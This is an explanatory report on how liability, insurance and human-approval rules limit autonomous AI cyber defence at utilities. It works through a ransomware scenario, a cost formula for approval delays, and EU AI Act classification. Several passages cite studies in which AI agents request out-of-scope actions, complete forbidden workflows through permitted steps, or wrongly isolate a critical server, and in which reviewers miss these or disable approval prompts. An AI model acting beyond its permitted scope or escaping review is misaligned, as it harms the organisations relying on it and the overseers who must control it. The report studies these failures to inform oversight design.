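# Liability, insurance and human approval rules as limits on autonomous cyber defence in regulated infrastructure

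## What an AI system may be asked to do during a cyberattack

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software that detects an attack on a computer network and acts against it without a person approving the action at the time. The actions are old and fairly simple, such as taking a machine off the network, blocking traffic from an address or disabling a user's account. Traditionally, someone in a security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches for attacks and responds to them, looked at the evidence and took the action. Software has taken some of these actions automatically for years. Newer software, usually running on a large language model, can read the evidence, compare several responses and choose one.

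Letting a system choose and carry out an action in this way is delegation. If an online shop delegates badly, it loses some sales. Power grids, hospitals and banks are regulated because people depend on them hour by hour, and a mistaken defensive action there can hurt the public as much as an attack would.

### One evening at an electricity company

The example in this section is an invented regional electricity company with a few hundred thousand customers. The break-in is based on a real one from 2025 that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, one criminal group got in through a malicious download, and a second group began working by hand about 70 minutes later. The second group destroyed the backups and released ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attackers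 can charge for the key.

A clerk at the electricity company picks up the malware on a laptop at 4:50 p.m., and the second group arrives at 6:00. At 6:05 the laptop's security software raises an alert because a program is reading the part of memory where Windows keeps hashes (scrambled copies) of passwords. An administrator logged in to the laptop remotely that day to fix a printer, so the attackers can steal the administrator's hash from that memory. *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) describes this as a common point of failure, since many systems accept the hash in place of the password.

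An AI system may be asked to triage alerts, which means judging whether each one is real. Triage changes nothing on the network, and a mistake either wastes half an hour or lets an attack go unnoticed.

The next decision is whether to isolate the laptop. If the security software cuts its connections, the clerk has to stop work, but one click restores them. If the alert was false, the company has lost very little.

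Disabling the administrator's account is a harder decision, although it also takes one click. If the account stays active, the attackers can use it to move between machines or to return after the SOC has removed them. If the SOC disables it, anything else that depends on it also stops, perhaps including the nightly backup or the remote access of the person who should be making repairs. MalwareTech observes that organisations often skip this step for fear of the disruption.

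By twenty to seven the office file servers are being encrypted, and the company must decide whether to cut the link between its office IT and its operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Here these are the control room's displays, the substation devices that report on and operate switches, and the protection relays that disconnect a line when a fault occurs. Losing office IT would stop email and billing, while losing OT could leave the company unable to monitor or control its grid. The two networks are linked because each depends on the other. The control room, for example, may need the office network for software licences or a manufacturer's remote support.

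Cutting the link keeps the ransomware out of the control room, but the control room must then work alone, which staff can't improvise during an attack. Governments now tell operators to prepare for this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) lists the steps in order: identify the vital systems and the customers who depend on them, map every connection, build points where staff can separate the networks, then write an isolation plan and test it. POWER's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* explains that the American version asks utilities to be able to run safely for weeks to months while cut off.

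Two decisions remain, and neither stops the attack. Someone must notify the regulator, which commits the company to an account of events before the facts are settled. Someone must also decide when to restore service, which means choosing which servers to bring back first and judging whether the backups are clean and whether the attackers still have a working account. Restoring service has become slower and riskier because ransomware groups now target what companies need to recover, including backups and identity management systems, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

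Dealing with the laptop, the account and the link is containment, meaning action that stops an attack spreading. Notifying the regulator and restoring service belong to incident command, which is authority over the whole response, including what to shut down. Although dealing with the link is containment, it changes how the grid runs, so a sensible company would reserve it for whoever is in command. The distinction matters because a company might let software isolate laptops but never consider letting it write to the regulator.

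On 1 September 2026, attackers encrypted the office systems of Stadtwerke Landsberg, a German municipal utility, and knocked out its telephones. Staff isolated the internal networks and disconnected from the internet, and the power stayed on, according to TD World's *Cyberattack on German Public Utility Highlights Broader Resiliency Landscape* (2026). DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026) describes a similar disruption to an electric cooperative's billing and telephones.

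Attacks that reach operational technology (OT) can shut down or damage physical equipment. In Poland in December 2025, attackers disrupted about 30 wind, solar and heat-and-power sites and damaged some equipment beyond repair, though nobody lost power. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that they got in through exposed network devices at the sites. Cutting the link to an office network would therefore probably have done little. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that a small British power plant was offline for four days in July 2026, also with no noticeable effect on national supply.

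### The ladder of delegation

A company can hand over more or less of that evening. Four rungs cover the range.

| Rung | What the system does | What people do | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Sorts and explains alerts, proposes a response | Approve every action | The system recommends isolating the laptop; an analyst does it |
| Runs a fixed playbook | Carries out a set sequence when set conditions occur | Write the sequence beforehand | Any password-theft alert isolates the machine at once |
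| Chooses among permitted actions | Assesses the situation and picks from a list | Set the list and its limits | The system weighs the laptop against the account, and disables the account |
| Directs the response | Orders the whole effort, including shutdown, notification and restoration | Set the goals and can step in | The system cuts the link, notifies the regulator and schedules the recovery |

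At the advising level a human is in the loop, so the system takes no action until a person approves it. At the other levels a human may be on the loop, which means the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person can stop the action or reverse it afterwards.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale, with five levels ranging from a model that returns one fixed answer per request to one that plans, acts and learns continuously. That scale describes how independently the software can work, whereas the ladder above describes how much authority the company has given it. A company may allow even a very capable model only to give advice.

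The distinction that causes most confusion is between a fixed playbook and a system that chooses among responses, because both act without a person at the keyboard. A playbook that isolates any machine showing signs of password theft will do so within a second, unsupervised. But a person made that decision months earlier, wrote it down, and can predict what the rule will do with the next such alert. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) say in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that what matters for policy is where the authority to decide lies. Ordinary automation executes actions that people have already approved, while an agentic system (one that plans and acts towards a goal) evaluates the context and selects among several permitted responses. By their definition, a fixed playbook is not agentic defence, however fast it runs.

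If a playbook isolates the wrong machine, investigators can trace the error to a rule and the person who approved it. If an AI system acted on the administrator's account rather than the laptop, and the nightly backup failed as a result, they have to reconstruct the choice from logs and model states. Yazdinejad and colleagues expect responsibility in such cases to be spread across designers, vendors, deployers and operators. AI systems are also harder to test. A company can try out a playbook's ten rules one by one, but it cannot list in advance every situation in which an AI system will have to choose.

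The line is less clear in practice, because many playbooks fire when a statistical model's confidence passes a threshold. A "fixed" rule can therefore fire wrongly when the model is wrong about whether the rule's conditions hold. A higher rung is also not always more dangerous. A system that can choose only between two reversible actions on office laptops is probably safer than a crude playbook that can cut the OT link.

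### How fast the attackers are

Two time limits matter in these incidents. The exploitation window is the time between someone publishing working attack code for a flaw and attackers using it. Breakout time is how long an attacker needs to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. At five past six, the electricity company's limit is the breakout time.

Many widely quoted figures on attack speed come from CrowdStrike, which sells defensive software and has an interest in making the race between attackers and defenders look close. Its average breakout time for 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than a year earlier, and the fastest case took 27 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’*. In the first half of 2026, it found that attackers started using public attack code within 48 hours in 88% of cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds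 AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). By November the figure was 91%, and the quickest case took 35 minutes, according to Cerrudo's *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (2026).

Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's intelligence chief, said that an AI agent working for an attack group the company calls Vault Panda issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). He also said CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in 30 days, more than in the whole previous year. These are one company's counts under its own definitions, and Meyers gave them in an interview at CrowdStrike's own conference.

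Mandiant sells response services too, but its figures come from break-ins its staff investigated, and they give mixed evidence on how much faster response would help. The median time for one criminal group to hand access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, which makes the hand-off nearly automatic, so the 22 seconds is not the time available to respond. Help Net Security notes that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of investigations. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, and faster containment doesn't help until someone notices the attacker.

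People with no defensive product to sell are more sceptical about AI but no more reassuring about how much time defenders have. MalwareTech points out that breakout times were already falling steadily before ChatGPT appeared. The essay's stronger argument is that the 29 minutes have to cover everything from first alert to containment. In many organisations, the SOC raises the incident and other departments decide what to do, sometimes over days. If that decision takes half an hour, the average attacker will break out before containment, even if an AI system triages the alert in a millisecond.

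The essay's September claim that attackers were not adopting AI at scale dated quickly. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice in response to a surge in criminal use of autonomous hacking frameworks, which were originally tools for legitimate testers. They look for default passwords and misconfigured systems rather than new flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The agency's annual review, published the same month, likewise found that none of the AI use it saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's summary, *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). So AI is making familiar attacks quicker and cheaper, but an approval process that takes hours was already too slow for the average ransomware crew.

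### What defensive systems do in practice

Defenders mostly use AI at the lower levels of autonomy. Lazer and colleagues list products such as Microsoft Security Copilot and Exabeam Copilot, which help analysts with suspicious emails, threat intelligence and incident response. Fixed playbooks are also common. MalwareTech says nearly every endpoint security product can quarantine a machine automatically, without generative AI, and complains that organisations have put availability first. In July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues judged systems that choose their own response without a person to be largely conceptual or at an early stage. They found that most real deployments, especially in critical infrastructure, work within predefined rules and human oversight.

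In their own grid scenario, a defence system in a substation spots malicious commands aimed at the protection relays and, within milliseconds, isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic and blocks outside sources. They add that in current practice such a system could act only on the network, and could not alter relay logic or operate physical switches without human authorisation. The scenario assumes that failures could cascade through a grid quickly enough to require a response within milliseconds, but none of the attack measurements above supports a deadline that short.

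Official advice is similar. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* describes how AI could run several playbooks in parallel when incidents pile up, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI would propose containment actions for human responders to review.

### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

The NCSC offered an explanation for this caution on 21 September 2026 in *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The piece starts from a maxim credited to the security researcher Halvar Flake that the attacker's problems are all technical, while the defender's are all political.

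*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) argues that automated systems do well when they get a clear signal of success, as attackers do when an exploit works or fails. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defensive action affects the live system it is meant to protect, and a bad firewall rule can cause the outage the defender feared. Because success is hard to measure and mistakes can do serious damage, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Some boards would see little difference between an attack that takes down their IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can't reprimand an attacker.

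Chismon advises defenders to rate each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and to automate the least risky first, often tasks that only inform a human. The NCSC is itself planning a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield. Proving that an action is low-risk remains an unsolved problem. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon wants research into how to show this conclusively, for instance by using AI on traffic logs to establish every route by which clients connect to a system.

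Those five ratings distinguish fairly well between the electricity company's options that evening. Isolating the laptop affects one clerk, has predictable effects and can be reversed with a click. Nobody can know how much disabling the administrator's account would affect until someone has listed everything that runs under it, which is a small example of the NCSC's research problem. Cutting the OT link rates badly on nearly everything unless the company has rehearsed it. Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout similarly says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action on OT and medical systems can disrupt as much as the attack.

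Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, objects that attackers have constraints too, since an agent that scans the wrong target or exposes its operator can lead to an arrest. That is fair, though the risk must matter less to criminals whom no court can reach. MalwareTech had argued earlier the same month that alerts for password theft are rarely false and should immediately trigger isolation and an account lockout, because a company can reconnect a laptop but cannot "un-ransom a network". MalwareTech and the NCSC agree on isolating the laptop but disagree on the account, which MalwareTech would lock first and ask about afterwards.

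Liability, insurance and human approval requirements are often thought to slow the delegation of cyber defence to AI systems. A court may make a company pay for wrongful containment, meaning containment of something harmless or containment that does more damage than the attack would have done, but also for acting too late. Insurers may influence delegation through the questions they ask before selling cover and the losses their policies exclude. Human approval requirements are sometimes binding law and often only advice. These three factors may also reinforce one another. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that even the non-binding American guidance on isolating operational technology will be hard to ignore after an incident, and expects it to come up in regulators' examinations, insurance disputes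 and lawsuits.

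## What waiting for a human costs and what it prevents

When a company requires human approval, a real attack continues while the request waits. The wait gives a reviewer the chance to notice that the alert is false, or that the proposed action would do more damage than the attack. Whether approval is worth the delay depends on how likely the alert is to be real, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how good the reviewer is at spotting mistakes.

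### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop can only stop or reverse it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can stop or reverse the action in time to matter.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper about robots and other physical AI in infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) add a "human in command", who sets the goals and limits within which the system works. They would let software balance electricity load on its own, since that takes milliseconds, but would require approval before it restores service.

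These definitions specify the order of events but not whether the person makes any difference. Suppose the electricity company's system flags the administrator's account to be disabled and gives the night analyst ten seconds to respond. The analyst is in the loop if the account stays active when the time runs out without a response, and on the loop if the system then disables it, though the screen may look the same in both cases.

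Neither arrangement gives the analyst much of a chance. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers took a median of 16 seconds over the barest approval prompt, and 33 to 39 seconds when the screen showed enough history to judge the request. In ten seconds, an analyst can click a button but can't find out what runs under the account. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies AI agent incidents by type of failure, reports that in 54 of 60 failed interventions with more autonomous agents, the user regained control late or not at all.

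When an analyst approves every action, waiting for approval delays the response without changing the outcome. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes approval of each action at machine speed as theatre and predicts that organisations would eventually remove it. Some users of AI agents have already removed approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review, and in 80 of those the user had switched the prompts off.

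An analyst who can only reverse automated actions after they happen is on the loop. When the system disconnects a clerk's laptop, this is nearly as good as prior approval, since the analyst can reconnect it with one click. But if the system disables an administrator's account and an overnight backup fails as a result, reactivating the account doesn't restore the backup, and the analyst was out of the loop for that damage. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous cyber defence, raises another difficulty. Lifting a restriction early lets the attacker back in with the stolen credential, while keeping it in place costs the company more each hour, and the analyst still has to work out whether the attack is real.

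### When acting alone is better

The company's choice can be reduced to four quantities:

- p is the chance that the alert is a real attack.
- L is the extra loss from waiting for approval when the attack is real.
- C is the cost of a wrongful containment.
- q is the share of wrongful containments that a reviewer would stop.

If the system acts alone, a false alert causes a loss of C, so the expected loss is (1−p)C. If it waits, a real attack causes an extra loss of L, and a false alert causes the loss of C only when the reviewer misses the mistake. The expected loss from waiting is therefore pL + (1−p)(1−q)C.

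Comparing the two, acting alone is better when pL > (1−p)qC. The left side is what the delay is expected to cost and the right side is what the reviewer is expected to save. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p = qC / (L + qC)

The figures in this example are invented. For the administrator's account, half an hour's wait costs $0.4 million if the attack is real, disabling the account wrongly costs $2 million, and the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes. Then qC is $1.6 million and the break-even is 1.6/2.0, or 0.80, so the system should act alone only if it is at least 80% sure. With the same delay cost and catch rate, if the action is cutting the OT link and a mistake costs $20 million, the break-even rises to 16/16.4, about 0.98. For the laptop, where a mistake might cost $500 of the clerk's time, it falls to about 0.001, so the company should isolate the machine on almost any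 suspicion.

Under this rule, the system should act alone when the odds that the alert is real are better than qC/L, which is 4 to 1 for the account and 40 to 1 for the OT link. Faster attackers do more damage during the same wait. If they did ten times as much in the OT example, L would rise to $4 million and the required odds would drop to 4 to 1. Legal liability adds to C when containment is wrong and to L when it is late.

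Hossain and Calboreanu (2026) reach a much lower threshold in *From Reconnaissance to Response*. Using the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars, they would isolate the network once the probability of an attack passes 0.219. This is the $15 million cost of containment divided by the product of a $92.58 million expected loss and a 73.9% chance that the attacker succeeds.

Their threshold, however, comes from comparing containment with no containment, so the whole loss counts in favour of acting. A company deciding whether to ask first should count only the part of the loss that waiting adds. If waiting added 5% of that loss, about $4.6 million, and the reviewer caught 80% of mistakes, the break-even threshold would be about 0.72. A low threshold for containing an attack is therefore not a reason to contain it without approval.

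### How sure a system can be

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested ways of detecting and triaging attacks in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. In one experiment, 65 of the 114 alerts that reached triage (57%) pointed to a real attack. A language model then closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. Roughly nine in ten of the alerts it left open were real.

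That is enough for the account in the example above but not for the OT link. It also came with missed attacks, as 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected had no open alert left after triage. A rule about single alerts doesn't account for these misses, because an attack dismissed at triage never reaches the containment decision.

Better software raises p. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents a triage system that cut the share of missed attacks on its benchmark from 40.4% to 3.1%. The published scores imply that about 95% of the alerts the system labelled as attacks were real attacks. The paper still recommends human review for high-impact decisions.

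A benchmark figure like that depends heavily on what share of the alerts are real attacks. Suppose a system catches 97% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts. If half of all alerts are attacks, a flagged alert is real 99% of the time. If one in a hundred alerts is an attack, a flagged alert is real only 49% of the time. Live networks are usually closer to the second case. In Canale's simulation, simple matching rules found 73% of the attacks and raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A company therefore needs a value of p measured on its own alerts and for the action in question.

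### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that a reviewer always approves a correct containment. Reviewers sometimes refuse, and the attack then continues for much longer than the approval delay. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of correct containments and each refusal leads to a $10 million loss, the average cost of involving the reviewer in a real attack rises from $0.4 million to $1.36 million, and the break-even for the account drops from 0.80 to 0.54.

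A 10% refusal rate is realistic. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers refused 8% to 14% of harmless requests, most often with the most informative screen. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people doing security tasks with a language model, found that participants ignored correct advice, often because the model had worded it tentatively.

Attackers can also manipulate the inputs. If they learn that mass file-renaming triggers isolation, they can rename files on the server they most want offline, and the defence will isolate it. An average C calculated from past accidents would then be far too low. Attackers can also lower p. Canale's triage model dismissed even more attacks when the attackers planted cover stories in fields they could write to.

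Expected cost may be the wrong measure for some actions. A power company might refuse a 2% chance of blacking out a hospital whatever the expected benefit, but a rule based on averages would accept that risk if the benefit were large enough. The rule also treats the choice as all or nothing. In practice, a system can isolate the laptop at once and ask about the account, which reduces L because the attacker can reach fewer places while the analyst decides.

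### How often reviewers catch a mistake

Much of the doubt about human review comes from research on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. According to the report, the bias occurs in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, but its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Most of the recent experiments that estimate q concern AI agents doing office work or programming, so their results apply to containment only by analogy.

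Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Some broke it only in combination with earlier steps, such as sending an approved auditor a file that the agent had built from forbidden data. With a conventional prompt, reviewers approved 55% of the violating requests. Adding the user's instructions and a log of the agent's steps cut this to 32.5%. A screen that summarised the log in one statement of the consequences cut it to 24.2%, although the study was too small to show that this further drop was real. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps.

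In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Those who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Another group set standing rules in advance, but mostly chose to be asked each time, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133.

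Mistakes that leave no visible trace are harder to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not detect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have helped much.

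The table puts these catch rates into the earlier examples, keeping L at $0.4 million.

| Reviewers | Bad actions stopped (q) | Break-even for the account (C = $2 million) | Break-even for the OT link (C = $20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the worked example | 80% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 76% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Yan, approving every action | 60% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
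| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 39% | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Halving the reviewer's skill noticeably lowers the break-even point for disabling the account but barely changes it for cutting the OT link. The OT break-even point would still be 0.71 if the reviewer caught only one mistake in twenty. So evidence that people review badly is a fair argument for letting software disable accounts, but a weak one for letting it cut off a control room.

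Laboratory figures could be too high or too low for a working SOC. They may be too high because bad requests were common in these experiments, making up half of all requests in one and seven of 18 in another. When nearly every request is fine, people stop looking. Dissanayake and colleagues saw a hint of this. Programmers caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

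The figures may be too low because most participants were not experts at the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in what they were judging. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much less of it. Similarly, in the programming experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%.

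*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the closest thing to direct evidence on security analysts, follows six experienced analysts in a university SOC who used an AI assistant on 108 tickets. The assistant investigated alerts and drafted reports but could not change anything on the network. Analysts kept some or all of its text on 91% of tickets, yet agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the action it recommended, and they never added one it had not proposed.

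These analysts clearly did not approve everything. In seven cases the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. One of these was a plain error by the assistant, and the other six were judgement calls. Nobody independently checked which verdicts were right, so the study can't provide a value for q. When an analyst deleted an action, they may have caught a mistake or allowed an attack to continue. The analysts had also volunteered to use the tool and chose which alerts to use it on.

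The study shows how long proper review takes. The three regular users' median times to close a ticket ranged from 7.6 to 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A reviewer needs time to catch mistakes, and every extra minute raises L, so q and L are linked, although the formula treats them as separate. A company that demands a decision within ten seconds keeps L small but should expect q to be near zero.

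### The reviewer as a "liability sponge"

Critics of approval rules argue that a reviewer who can't really judge a request is there to take the blame. The company and the vendor can both say that a person signed off, which leaves the responsibility with an analyst who had ten seconds to decide. *AI Told Me To*, an online briefing on business liability for AI, credits the term "liability sponge" for such a reviewer to an analysis from Harvard Law. According to the briefing, the arrangement can also hurt the company, because putting someone without real control in the loop strengthens a claimant's negligence case.

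Fear of blame may also lower q. An opinion piece in CyberScoop predicts that nobody will want, or be allowed, to accept liability for overriding an AI whose decisions are statistically better. An analyst who follows a wrong recommendation shares the blame with the system, while one who overrules a right one takes it alone. That reasoning assumes the AI has the better record, though, and in containment fear of blame can also discourage analysts from approving action, because someone who approves an outage is easier to identify than someone who hesitated for twenty minutes. The university analysts only ever removed actions, which fits this pattern but may simply have been good judgement.

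The usual argument for waiting is that reviewers bring something the system lacks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that people can redirect an AI system that is stuck, and that they know about constraints on the organisation that the software has no information about. In the university SOC, for example, the assistant was repeatedly unsure about a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts closed 15 of these alerts as benign because they knew that students on that network often set up such tunnels.

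Some of what a human reviewer knows could be written down for the agent. *SecODD* (2026) describes an agent that mistakes an approved bulk migration of files for ransomware and isolates a critical server, and attributes the mistake partly to the company not telling the agent about planned changes. A shared calendar would have prevented this as well as a reviewer, and faster. The case for human review is stronger when nobody has recorded the relevant fact, which is common in unusual incidents.

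Review may also keep people skilled enough to take over when the software fails. One participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said of generating everything with AI, "my coding skills are getting rusty". *Bridging Expertise Gaps* found the opposite over a short period, as people who had started with the AI's help later did better on their own. Both could be true, since people learn from working through a problem with an AI but not from just clicking "approve".

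The skill argument therefore supports human review when analysts have time to do it properly. It doesn't justify making them approve every laptop isolation, where a mistake does almost no harm and repeated approvals lead them to stop reading what they approve. It also doesn't help an analyst who has ten seconds to decide on the OT link and will be blamed whatever they choose.

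## Which rules require a human to approve

Statutes that apply across sectors mostly don't require a person to approve a particular action, such as disabling an account, before defence software carries it out. They require that a person be able to intervene, or that a board or manager be responsible. Demands for prior approval come mainly from published advice, contracts and companies' own policies.

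### Rules ranked by force

A statute binds everyone it covers, and a regulator can usually fine those who break it. A regulator's expectation is its published view of what compliance involves. Courts don't have to follow that view, but the regulator's inspectors probably will. Guidance is published advice that nobody can enforce directly. A contract binds only the parties that signed it. Company policy has the least legal force, but it often decides what happens because engineers build it into system settings. For example, if the console requires an analyst's approval to disable an account, the analyst has to give it even where statutes would allow the system to act alone.

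Only statutes and contracts are mandates, which a court or regulator can enforce. Three pieces of guidance matter most for autonomous defence. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight partners wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The Directorate added a short note of its own in July (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

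| Kind of rule | Example | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk systems only, from December 2027) | Ability to intervene |
| Statute | GDPR, Article 22 (automated decisions that seriously affect someone) | Usually a human review afterwards, if the person asks |
| Statute | NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services | Responsible people: management approves and oversees security measures |
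| Regulator's expectation | Data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 | A reviewer with real power to change the decision, if the company relies on having one |
| Guidance | Joint OT principles, December 2025 | A human in the loop for most active AI control of OT |
| Guidance | Five Eyes paper, May 2026 | Approval before any high-impact action |
| Guidance | Australian note, July 2026 | Approval for higher-risk actions, plus the ability to interrupt and reverse |
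| Contract | Purchase terms, or an outsourced SOC's authority to act | Whatever the parties agree, which may be approval of each action |
| Company policy | Rules on who may disable an account | Whatever the company writes |

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely.

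The general oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act don't require a human to approve each action in advance. If software disables an administrator's account and an analyst can see that and switch it back on, the arrangement could satisfy the article. The same article sets a stricter rule for AI systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. Users of those systems generally may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers did not extend this requirement to critical infrastructure.

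Article 14 of the EU AI Act arguably requires human approval in some cases. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. When an action can't be reversed in time, asking a human beforehand may be the only effective oversight. This reading is plausible for cutting the link between office IT and operational technology, but far-fetched for isolating a laptop.

Companies that use a high-risk system have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In July 2026 the EU relaxed its general requirement for staff to understand AI but kept this duty, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). A company whose analyst can approve actions but not reject them would be unlikely to meet this duty.

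### Whether a containment agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry does not include hospitals or banks, though other parts of the Act cover some of their AI.

For the electricity company's defence software, the classification takes five steps:

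1. Is it an AI system at all? The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) exclude software that only executes rules people wrote, so a plain fixed playbook falls outside. A playbook triggered by a machine-learning model probably doesn't.
2. Will the company use it in managing and operating one of the listed kinds of infrastructure?
3. Has the national government identified the company as a critical entity under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive? The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat this as a condition, so identical software can be high-risk at one utility and not at its neighbour.
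4. Is the software a safety component?
5. Does an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks apply? McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, expects this to matter little, since anything that directly protects physical infrastructure does more than a narrow task.

The fourth step decides most cases. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The Commission's draft takes the same position, and its examples include an AI honeypot, a decoy that lures attackers, which finds and neutralises threats in real time. So software can act against an attacker on its own without becoming high-risk.

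Suppose the company is a designated critical entity and its agent isolates office laptops, blocks traffic and disables office accounts. The agent is intended only for cybersecurity and does not control physical equipment. On the Commission's reading, it is not high-risk, so Article 14's human oversight requirement does not apply and the AI Act allows the agent to act without human approval.

Suppose an agent monitors readings from the substations and triggers a safe shutdown when they look dangerous, whether the cause is an intruder or a failing transformer. Detecting situations that may directly cause physical harm and triggering a safe stop are two of the six safety functions in the Commission's draft. The agent is high-risk because it performs these functions and helping against attackers isn't its sole purpose.

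An agent that can cut the OT link falls between these cases. Its purpose is cybersecurity, which suggests it is excluded. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and an attacker is presumably a third party. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an electricity example in which the excluded software only alerts staff and runs independently of the OT systems that control the grid. The agent does more, because it can cut the link itself.

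The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the question harder two months after the Commission published its draft. It adds a paragraph under which AI systems qualify as safety components if their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can therefore qualify because of what its failure would cause, even if nobody intended it for safety. If a wrongful cut could leave the control room blind and put people at risk, the agent seems to qualify.

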